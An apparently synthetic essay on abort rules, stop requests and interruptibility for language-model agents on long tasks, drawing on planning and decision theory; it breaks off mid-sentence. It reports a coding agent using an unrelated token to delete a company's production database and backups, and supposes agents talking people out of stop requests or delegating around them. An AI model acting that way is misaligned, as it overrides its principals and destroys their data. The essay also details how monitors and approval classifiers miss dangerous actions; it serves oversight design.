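# Interruptibility and Abort Rules for Language-Model Agents on Long Tasks

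## What it means to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a web browser or database client carries it out, and the software feeds the result back to the model, which chooses again. Interrupting an agent means stopping this loop before the task is complete. The agent may stop itself by following an abort rule, which defines when the remaining steps are no longer acceptable. A person may also stop it with a request, for reasons the agent may not know or agree with. A good abort rule does not necessarily make an agent easy for other people to stop.

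*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a user asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, find the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. It works through these steps until the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, a problem the plan did not cover. The agent has no information about the cap or what other rules might apply, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

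Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the harness. According to Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, the harness stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps state between model calls, limits which actions the model may take, and holds memory and recovery data outside the model. Liu separates it from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. The most important point for interruption is that the model only proposes actions. A model can write that it is stopping and then propose another deletion on the next turn, so the run is over when the harness stops passing on its tool calls. Every harness that Liu compared has at least a crude stop of this kind, a ceiling on the number of turns. A ceiling keeps an agent from running forever, but it applies regardless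 of what the agent is doing, so it can cut off a good run one step before the end or leave a bad one running until the limit.

### Why long runs raise the question

Someone who asks an agent for one small change can look at the result and object, but long runs are harder to supervise, and they are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and that an update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer still. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models did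 less well where success depends on judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful. Deciding whether a half-finished plan is still acceptable often looks more like that kind of work than like writing code that a test can check. Models may therefore get better at long tasks without getting equally better at knowing when to drop them.

Errors build up over a long run. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Based on annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA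 (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the paper acknowledges that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A mistake can also spread without any visible sign. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how later steps can reuse an early error, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, as if it were correct, so that the final output is consistent with itself but wrong. As runs lengthen, agents increasingly patch the local symptom without checking the original assumption. *ASIWorld* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents in a simulated survival world. Most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error, but they lost details over long stretches when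 no error signal prompted them. This makes abort rules hard to write, because the runs that most need aborting may show no visible error.

Some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of tool calls on the company's public interface were apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, based on Claude's classification of the calls. Even a low rate per action can make an irreversible action likely over a long task. If such actions were distributed at random, about 55% of 100-action runs would contain at least one. They surely are not, and many long coding runs will contain none.

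A single action can do serious damage before anyone can interrupt the agent. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups with one call to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time to type a stop request, especially for someone who doesn't know there is anything to stop. The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the provider's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised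 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss on a production server.

Users don't watch every step of a long task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default requires the user to approve each action, but Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. That works as long as someone is watching and can step in before the harm is done. Claude Code also has a mode in which the user approves a whole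 plan before anything happens and can intervene later. But the user approves that plan based on the facts at the start, and an abort rule has to cover the case where those facts have changed by the fiftieth step.

### The abort rule

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server, and the agent plans ten steps. In steps 1 to 3 it copies the records, and in steps 4 to 6 it checks the copy against the original. At step 7 it deletes the original. In steps 8 to 10 it connects the company's applications to the new database, removes the old passwords and writes a report. A careful engineer would connect the applications before deleting anything, but agents do not always plan so carefully. The company has no other backup, so step 7 is the point of no return, the step after which nobody can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of time, effort and money.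 The definition includes this limit because actions called irreversible can often be partly undone. PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup, and Crane's team set about rebuilding later bookings by hand from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Now write $h_t$ for the history just before step $t$: the instructions the agent has received, every action it has taken and every result that came back. Write $p_t$ for the remaining plan, meaning the steps from $t$ onwards as the agent currently intends them. Let $A(h_t)$ be the set of remaining plans that are acceptable given that history. The abort rule is then:

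$$\text{continue if } p_t \in A(h_t); \text{ otherwise halt.}$$

The acceptability test checks whether $p_t$ belongs to $A(h_t)$. Deciding what $A$ should contain is hard, but the form of the rule already implies that the test judges only the remaining steps. Finished work matters only through the state it left behind and what the agent learned from it, so having completed six steps is not in itself a reason to take the seventh.

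The set also depends on the history, so the same list of steps can be acceptable in one run and unacceptable in another. Just before step 7, the remaining plan is to delete the old copy, connect the applications, remove the passwords and report. If the checks matched every record, that plan is presumably acceptable. If step 5 turned up 300 missing customers, the agent should halt, even though the plan is identical.

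Suppose instead that the agent discovers the missing customers at step 8. The remaining plan may well fail the test. If it does, the abort rule fires correctly but too late, because the old records are already gone and halting also leaves the company's applications without a database.

The halt applies to a plan and doesn't determine what the agent does next. The agent might report the 300 missing customers and wait, or it might make a new plan to copy them across and start the checks again, then carry on because the new plan passes the test. If the rule permits this, a halt can end within a second without anyone being told.

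### The stop request

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. A stop request is a principal's instruction to pause, change or end a run, and it applies whatever the agent thinks of the remaining plan.

Suppose every check has passed and the agent is about to begin step 7 when the company's database manager tells it to stop. A lawyer may have just asked the company to preserve the old records, or the manager may prefer to do this tomorrow. As far as the agent can tell, $p_7$ is in $A(h_7)$, so it has no reason to halt under the abort rule. It will stop if it treats the message as a stop request, but if it treats the message as more evidence about the plan, it may weigh that evidence and delete the old copy anyway.

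Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. An agent cannot reliably find such reasons by checking its plan against its own history, because the user may not have stated them yet.

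The word "request" follows Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Much of the earlier theory assumes a shutdown button, which Thorstad replaces with a general shutdown request that someone may make with a button or in another way. Thorstad also limits the duty to shut down to specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances. That seems reasonable, but if the agent judges whether those circumstances hold, the request starts to turn back into an abort rule.

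### Four things that "stop" can mean

Pausing a run stops the agent where it is and keeps its record intact so that it can resume. A ten-minute pause after step 4 of the database move does almost no harm, but a week-long pause may do more, because the old database will have gained new customers who are missing from the copy.

Redirecting an agent means changing its task while it keeps running. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark in which users add to, revise or retract a request partway through a web task, where earlier actions have lasting effects, and tests six language models on it. Redirection is in some ways harder for an agent than a plain halt, because the agent has to work out which of its finished steps are still useful for the new request.

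Ending a run means the harness stops the agent's loop for good. Any changes the agent has already made remain, so a database it was copying stays half-copied.

Shutting down the model stops every run that relies on it, including those of users who had no complaint, whereas ending one run leaves the model available to everyone else. The database manager can end a run but usually cannot shut down the model, because whoever hosts the model controls that. Theoretical work on shutdown mostly treats an agent as one continuing thing, so ending its run and shutting it down are the same event. With language models these are separate events, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

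### Interruptibility and corrigibility

Researchers, companies and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 included interruptibility in their published consensus on managing the risks of agents. They define an agent as interruptible if its operators can safely pause, redirect or stop it at any time and reverse what it has done, and if it cannot tamper with the controls. This is a demanding definition, because after step 7 of the database move even an immediate stop does not meet the requirement for reversal. Engineers also have to build the system so that tampering is impossible, since good behaviour by the model is not enough to meet that requirement.

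In a narrower sense, an agent is interruptible if authorised people can pause, redirect or stop it at any point without its interfering, whether or not its actions can be reversed. This definition has the advantage of separating whether the agent obeys from whether it has done damage. An agent that stops as soon as it is told to, just after step 7, is interruptible in this sense even though the old database is already gone.

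The term was used earlier in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines a safely interruptible agent as one that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Its test is a small grid in which one tile halts the agent half the time. A button off the direct route disables the halting, and a safely interruptible agent does not press it.

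Corrigibility is broader than interruptibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist being switched off. They set four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tell the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so that any agent it creates is also corrigible.

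An abort rule guarantees none of this. An agent might halt on every bad plan and still talk the database manager out of a stop request, or hand the deletion to a second agent that never receives the request. Whether the rule is a reliable criterion for interrupting agents therefore depends on whether it triggers when it should (before step 7 in the database move), whether halting at that point leaves the company's data and customers safe, and whether following the rule makes an agent any easier for somebody else to stop.

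## Stating when the remaining steps are no longer acceptable

Under the abort rule, an agent halts when its remaining plan $p_t$ is outside the acceptable set $A(h_t)$, so whoever writes the rule must decide which plans belong in that set. Developers of robots and planning software faced much the same decision decades before language-model agents existed.

### Earlier rules for dropping a plan

In classical planning, a program works out a whole sequence of actions before executing any of them. It uses descriptions of each action's preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and its effects. Execution monitoring means comparing the world with these descriptions while the plan runs. A simple monitor checks only the preconditions of the next action. A more thorough one works backwards from the goal, collects the conditions that the remaining actions need but won't produce, and checks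 whether they all hold now.

The difference matters in the database move. Deleting the old database at step 7 requires only that it exists, but connecting the applications at step 8 requires a complete new database. If 300 customers are missing from the copy, the simple monitor allows the deletion and raises the alarm only at step 8. The thorough monitor halts the plan before step 7, because nothing in steps 7 to 10 would add the missing customers. An acceptability test should therefore cover all the remaining steps, not just the next one.

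Later research on belief-desire-intention agents dealt with how often to reconsider. These agents store their information about the world (beliefs), their objectives (desires) and their chosen course of action (intentions) separately. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe one that sequences arriving aircraft, then on trial at Sydney airport. The wind can change while the system is calculating a landing order or while aircraft are following it. Rao and Georgeff propose that the system keep its chosen plan and reconsider it only after a potentially significant change. Reconsidering after every change, as decision theory would require, uses up time that the system needs for acting, and running to the end regardless, as an ordinary program would, may miss the goal. Their proposal assumes that the system can recognise significant changes instantly, which is doubtful for language-model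 agents because their early errors can pass through later steps without any visible sign.

A commitment in this framework comes with a termination condition, under which the agent gives up the intention. This is a direct ancestor of the abort rule. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define several kinds of agent by this condition alone:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
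- A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or the intention is no longer one of its goals.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, given their axiom that no agent holds an intention forever. They must also assume that the agent's beliefs are true to conclude that it has succeeded. A database agent that wrongly believes its copy is complete would satisfy the theorem even if it loses customer records.

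None of these agents would necessarily halt before step 7, because even with 300 customers missing, the agent can still finish the move in some form and the company still wants it finished. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that will change its ends but won't reconsider its means once it has committed to them. That agent would be a poor choice here, because the company's goal is fine and the problem is with the means.

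*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) also specifies commitment by the conditions for dropping a goal. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives a version with an escape clause. An agent that holds a goal $p$ for a reason $q$ keeps the goal until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$ is false. An acceptability test can be used as $q$. If $q$ is "the copy matches the original", the agent drops the deletion as soon as it finds a mismatch. But the theory doesn't specify what $q$ should be, and choosing it is most of the difficulty.

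Levesque and colleagues also considered what an agent owes to others when it gives up. In their example, a driver leading another home in a convoy realises that they don't know the way. If each driver has only a personal commitment, nothing prevents the leader from speeding off and leaving the other puzzled. Under a joint commitment, a member who privately discovers that the goal is impossible drops it but takes on the goal of making this known to the rest. An abort rule needs a similar requirement, or an agent may halt correctly but leave the database manager waiting for a migration that has stopped.

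### Four forms of the test

$r(p_t)$ is the probability that the remaining plan causes serious harm, and $V(p_t)$ is the plan's expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Both depend on the history $h_t$.

| Test | The agent continues if | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | the rules allow every step in $p_t$ | rules about actions |
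| Risk limit | $r(p_t) \le r_{\max}$ | a probability of harm and a limit |
| Value threshold | $V(p_t) \ge \theta$ | probabilities and values of outcomes, and a threshold |
| Comparison | $V(p_t) > V(\text{abort})$ | the same estimates, plus the value of halting now |

The permission test is the easiest to enforce, because the harness can compare each proposed tool call with a list and needs no forecast. A rule against deleting storage without a person's approval would have blocked the call that wiped the PocketOS database, if the harness had recognised what the call did. The test is weaker against combinations of permitted actions. An agent allowed to read customer records, write files and upload files to a public website could publish the customer list. Whether an action is permitted can also depend on what has already happened. The company wants the agent to delete the old database only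 after the records fully match, so the rule has to include that condition, and someone has to think of each such condition in advance.

A risk limit handles combinations better if the agent or another model can predict their effects, but it doesn't account for benefits. A 2% limit allows an agent to take a 1% risk of losing the database to save somebody a minute, but not a 3% risk to rescue the database from a failing disk. That rigidity may be an advantage for harms that a company would never knowingly accept for the sake of convenience. For everything else, it makes sense to weigh the benefits too, using a test based on expected value.

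### What a halt costs

Suppose a successful migration is worth 100 to the company and a failed one costs it 500. If $r$ is now the probability that the migration fails, then

$$V(\text{continue}) = 100(1-r) - 500r = 100 - 600r.$$

Continuing has an expected value of 40 at a 10% risk of failure and −80 at a 30% risk. The expected value is zero at a risk of one in six, about 17%, so an obvious rule is to stop whenever it falls below zero.

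Halting also carries a penalty. At step 3 the penalty is 5, because the agent only has to discard a partial copy and explain why it stopped. After step 7 it rises to 200, because halting then leaves the applications without a database to use.

| Point in the run | Risk of failure | Continuing | Aborting | "Stop below zero" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 10% | 40 | −5 | continue | continue |
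| Step 3 | 30% | −80 | −5 | halt | halt |
| After step 7 | 10% | 40 | −200 | continue | continue |
| After step 7 | 30% | −80 | −200 | halt | continue |

When the risk is 30%, following the rule saves the company 75 on average at step 3 but costs it 120 on average after step 7. After step 7, the rule does the most damage when the risk is just above the threshold. At a risk of 17%, continuing loses 2 on average, whereas following the rule loses 200.

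Moving the threshold to another fixed value doesn't solve this, because the correct cut-off is −5 at step 3 (a 17.5% risk) and −200 after step 7 (a 50% risk). At each step, the agent has to compare the plan's value with the current value of aborting, which sometimes means halting a plan with a positive value. If the copy passes all its checks at step 6, for example, the company briefly has two good databases and might value the spare at 60. Deleting the spare as part of a plan worth 40 would then be a mistake, even though the plan is well above the zero threshold.

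Continuing with a 30% chance of disaster is hardly acceptable in the everyday sense, even if it beats the alternative, and the company would want to know. So there is a case for using the zero threshold to trigger an alarm that calls in a person, and comparing continuing with the alternative to decide what the agent does in the meantime.

The comparison can still go wrong if "abort" only means giving up. Suppose the agent can pause at step 3 to ask the database manager a question. Pausing subtracts 5 from the expected value, but the answer would reduce the risk of failure from 10% to 2%. Pausing is then worth $100 - 600 \times 0.02 - 5 = 83$, more than twice the value of carrying on. The value of aborting should therefore be the value of the best thing the agent could do after it halts, including asking for help or making a better plan.

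The value of continuing has to include later chances to halt. Suppose there is a 30% chance at step 3 that the copy is bad, and that nothing else can go wrong. If the agent treats its plan as a fixed list of ten steps, continuing is worth −80 and it should halt now. But steps 4 to 6 are checks. If they catch every bad copy and the agent then halts at a cost of 5, continuing is worth

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 5 = 68.5.$$

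The agent should continue to the checks and stop there if necessary. Real checks miss some errors, which lowers this figure. The agent also can't stop as easily once it reaches step 7, so the test just before that step is the most important one in the run.

### Risk that builds up across plans

An agent can pass a forward-looking test every time and still run a large risk overall. Suppose the company sets a limit of 2% on serious failure, and the agent's first plan carries a risk of exactly 2%. The plan passes. The agent runs into an obstacle, drops the plan and makes a new one, which also carries 2% and also passes. If this happens until the agent has carried out twenty plans, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure is

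$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

Every check met the 2% limit. The same thing can happen without obstacles if the agent plans only a few steps at a time, because a 200-step job planned in blocks of ten steps also requires twenty plans.

Calculating expected value doesn't automatically prevent it. On the migration's figures, a plan with a 2% risk has an expected value of 88. But if the company receives the 100 only once, after the twentieth plan, and any serious failure before then ends the job at a cost of 500, the whole run has an expected value of about −99. The agent overvalued each plan by assuming it would be the last one needed, even though after five or six failed plans it should have expected to need more.

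A running total fixes the first problem and limits the second. Let $R$ be the limit for the whole run and $r_i$ the predicted risk of the $i$th plan. The agent may begin plan $k$ only if

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k \le R.$$

If the individual predictions are right, their sum is never smaller than the true combined probability, so the limit holds even if the risks are not independent. Under a 2% limit for the run, twenty plans could carry a risk of only 0.1% each on average. The total should count only the risks the agent took. A plan it dropped before reaching the deletion adds very little to the total.

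A reasonable objection to this is that a risk the agent has already survived is over, so a forward-looking decision-maker would ignore it, just as it would ignore money already spent. If each of the twenty plans had earned its own 100, the company might reasonably have wanted all of them. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses "separability" to mean that the best choice in one branch of a decision tree does not depend on the rest of the tree. Maximising expected utility has this property, but a running total seems to break it. Two agents with identical databases and remaining plans may get different verdicts because one has used up more of its allowance.

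The objection shows that a running total reflects how much risk the company will tolerate for the whole job, not the value of the next plan. Companies do set such limits. The simplest way to account for one is to treat the remaining risk allowance as part of the agent's current situation. The two agents are then in different situations, and the test can again be based only on the current situation and the remaining steps.

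In an emergency, the comparison also takes priority over the running total. If the allowance runs out just after step 7, halting may be more dangerous than finishing. The agent should then take whichever remaining course carries the least risk, including calling someone, and should not begin anything new.

### When the verdict may change

The agent applies its test to much the same plan again and again. If the plan was acceptable at step 3, what could make it unacceptable at step 6? For an agent that maximises expected utility there is a fairly exact answer. Jaffray writes the expected utility of a plan in two equivalent ways:

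$$\sum_i P(e_i)\,u(c_i) = \sum_j P(A_j)\Big[\sum_{e_i \subset A_j} P(e_i \mid A_j)\,u(c_i)\Big].$$

The left side adds up the utility $u$ of the consequence $c_i$ of each detailed outcome $e_i$, weighted by the outcome's probability. The right side groups the outcomes by what the agent may learn along the way, $A_j$, such as "the records match" or "records are missing". The bracket is the expected utility of the rest of the plan once the agent has learned $A_j$. Improving one bracket never worsens another, so a plan that is best overall must also be best within every group that has nonzero probability. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from the plan when it learns which group it is in.

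This property is called dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) defines it to mean that a course of action that is optimal at one decision point is also optimal when judged from any earlier one. A course of action that is optimal when judged from an earlier point must also be optimal at the later one, if the agent had some chance of reaching it. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and keep the same attitude to risk.

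For such an agent, an optimal plan stays optimal unless new information arrives, and it can stay optimal even then if it already provides for that information. For example, "delete if the records match, otherwise halt" is still the best plan after a mismatch, and following it means halting. A list of ten steps with no such provision fails the test after the same mismatch. If an engineer reading a log sees the verdict change when no tool has returned anything new and no one has given an instruction, then one of the two verdicts was probably wrong, or the weights behind them have shifted.

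The guarantee applies to comparisons between plans, not to a fixed threshold. By step 9 the applications are running and the company already has most of the benefit. Removing the old passwords takes a little effort and produces nothing visible, so the remaining steps might be worth −1 and fail a zero threshold even though nothing unexpected has happened. If leaving the passwords in place would be worth −20, finishing is still the better plan.

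Even an agent with stable desires and no outside news can, in odd cases, come to reject the rest of its plan. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* constructs such cases for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. In one, a predictor has wired two buttons according to which of them it expects you to press. Under one version of the theory, the only plan you can rationally choose beforehand is to press both, but once you have pressed the first, you should leave the second alone. These cases require someone to predict the agent's choices and arrange the payoffs to match, which is uncommon in database work.

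Caution can cause a more practical failure. When nobody knows how risky a plan is, a company might want the agent to consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the worst of them. Siniscalchi uses an urn to show how this rule can reverse the agent's verdict on a plan. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. You can choose a safe option or a bet. The safe option pays ½ if the drawn ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. The bet also pays 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, you are told so and then guess amber or blue, winning 1 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong.

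Before the draw, the best plan is to take the bet and choose blue if you have to. You then win on blue or green, which together make up 60 of the 90 balls, so the plan is worth ⅔ even in the worst case. Planning to choose amber is worth only ⅓ in the worst case, since there may be no green balls. If you then learn that the ball isn't green, blue is worth nothing in the worst case, since there may be no blue balls, and amber is worth ⅓. You now prefer amber, even though your plan already allowed for the ball not being green.

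There are three standard ways to deal with this, and they give different results here:

- A myopic chooser ignores the coming change of mind. It takes the bet intending to choose blue and then switches to amber, which from the start was worth only ⅓ in the worst case.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts the switch. It rules out the blue plan because it knows it won't follow it, compares the bet with the safe option on that basis, and takes the safe ½.
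- A resolute chooser takes the bet and sticks to blue, for a worst case of ⅔.

Resolute choice does best in this example, and it can protect an abort rule. If the agent decided at the start to delete the old database only after a full match, a resolute agent keeps to that condition at step 7, even if it has since found some reason to think that 300 missing customers don't matter. The danger is that the agent sticks to the ten steps but forgets the condition, which would be blind commitment again. The agent should stick to the whole plan, including its provisions for halting and for obeying a stop request.

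Resolute choice also has drawbacks. Jaffray points out that comparing every complete strategy at the start may be computationally intractable even for medium-sized problems, and asks why a later self should obey an earlier one. The second worry is milder for software, because the harness can enforce a condition regardless of the model's later preferences. Jaffray also examines a weaker commitment, in which each self rules out only the choices that belong to no undominated strategy. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy beats it whatever happens. This commitment prevents the agent from accepting losses only to return to where it started, but its choices can still combine into a dominated strategy.

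### Plans the agent cannot rank

So far the agent could always rank two plans or judge them equally good. Its preferences are incomplete if it can do neither for some pairs. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives the example of a scuba holiday and a safari whose attractions you can't compare. Instructions to agents often leave such gaps, because people rarely say how many days of delay a piece of data is worth.

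Suppose the database agent has three ways to finish. Plan A keeps all the order history and finishes on Friday. Plan A⁻ also keeps all the history but finishes on Monday. Plan B finishes tonight but loses the oldest orders. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and can't rank B against either. It starts with A, then switches to B, which gives up the Friday slot. Later it switches from B to A⁻. A test that rejects only plans the agent ranks below its current one allows both switches, so the agent ends up with A⁻ when it could have had A, even though it received no new information.

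Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, analyses a decision with this structure and proposes a rule to prevent the loss. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this as necessary. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a memory. A plan is permissible at a decision point if

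1. it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
2. no other plan that meets condition 1 was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

When the agent holds B and is considering A⁻, both meet condition 1. But at the start, A had eliminated A⁻, while nothing had eliminated B. B was therefore more choiceworthy than A⁻, so the agent has to keep B. It could also have kept A throughout, but it can't end up with A⁻.

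The rule never requires the agent to choose something it currently considers worse, because it uses the earlier verdict only to choose among plans that are acceptable now. Petersen proves that if the agent knows its decision tree, a plan that is permissible now remains so as the agent carries it out, and a continuation that is permissible later was permissible from the start. Under uncertainty, the proof for an agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each point assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof for a sophisticated chooser doesn't need this assumption, but such an agent may still miss an available improvement if it follows only plain Strong Maximality.

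(Petersen calls the chooser that looks ahead but ignores its own later changes of mind "naive", and reserves "myopic" for one that doesn't look ahead at all. Jaffray, following older usage, calls the former myopic.)

Petersen wrote partly in answer to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies, which would count against using such preferences to make agents accept shutdown. The proofs answer that theoretical argument, but an abort rule also has practical limits. Condition 2 is useless to an agent that has lost the record of what it turned down. An agent may also discover an option, such as a forgotten backup server, too late to use it. Petersen notes that complete preferences would not have prevented that mistake either. Finally, an agent following the rule chooses only among the plans it has listed, so it will never choose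 to halt unless halting is one of them.

Incomplete preferences also make the wording of the comparison test matter more. If the agent can rank every pair of options, "continue if continuing is better than aborting" and "continue unless aborting is better" differ only in ties. If it can't, they can differ on a large share of hard cases, because an agent that can't rank the two options will halt under the first wording and carry on under the second. Carrying on by default isn't necessarily irrational. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, uses incomplete preferences to help explain why people stay with the status quo and honour sunk costs. But the first wording is safer for the deletion at step 7, since an agent that halts unnecessarily can usually still delete the old database tomorrow.

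## Choosing when to check and how many errors to expect

An acceptability test can save the company's old database only if it runs before step 7. But every check takes time and can be wrong, and if the agent checks at every step for hundreds of steps, even a rare mistake is likely to happen at least once. Whoever writes the abort rule therefore also has to decide when to apply it.

### The missing check at PocketOS

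In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. According to founder Jer Crane, whose account appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage volumes, and Crane says nothing had warned the company of this.

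Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, the cloud provider, that customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway later recovered all the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know it was reversible. Euronews (2026) reports an outage of about that length. It makes sense for an abort rule to treat an action as irreversible if nobody involved knows how to undo it. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

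We know of the agent's wrong guess about the test environment only from its own later explanation, which is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But its actions show that a check could have stopped the run at two points, when it searched for a token outside the task and when it made the call to delete the volume. A check at the second point would have needed to find out which environment the volume belonged to. Asking the agent whether the deletion was safe would probably have produced the same wrong guess.

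### Four times to check

| When | What it can catch | What it costs | How late it may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A plan that is bad from the start | One review | Cannot fire on anything that comes up later |
| Before every action | Any bad action, planned or not | A check at every step, mostly on harmless actions | In time for that action, but perhaps long after the mistake behind it |
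| Every $k$ actions | Drift, and errors that build up | One check per $k$ actions | Up to $k-1$ actions late |
| Before irreversible actions | Damage that nobody could undo | Few checks, but something must recognise these actions | In time for the damage, but after any wasted work |

People seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Reviewing the plan wouldn't have helped PocketOS, though, because nobody had planned a deletion.

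A check after every tenth action catches an error 4.5 actions late on average, if the error is equally likely at any of the ten. That may be soon enough to catch a copy that is losing records, but it is too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. In the database move, checks after steps 5 and 10 would miss the point of no return at step 7. But a periodic check can cover the whole run, so it has a better chance of catching steps that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination.

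Checking only before irreversible actions requires the harness to recognise them, which is difficult. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a more mechanical criterion, which is whether an action would leave its sandbox. The sandbox is a restricted area where Codex normally works and can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

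Whether an action leaves the sandbox is only a rough proxy for whether it can be undone. Many of the reviewed actions are routine network requests, and an agent can destroy someone's unsaved work inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. But the harness can detect when an action leaves the sandbox without any information about the action's purpose.

A sensible schedule for the database move would have a person approve the plan, a monitor review the run every few steps, and the strictest check take place immediately before the deletion.

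### What happens when people approve every action

Approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for the tendency to tune out repeated prompts, can be severe. The company paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

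The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than an engineer responsible for a company's only database. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a model that judges each proposed action except reading files and editing files within the project. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the same study. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

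Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage. In PocketOS's case, a token that could only manage domains would have made the deletion impossible.

### False alarms over a long run

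Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a check wrongly rejects something acceptable. If a sound run goes through $n$ checks and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

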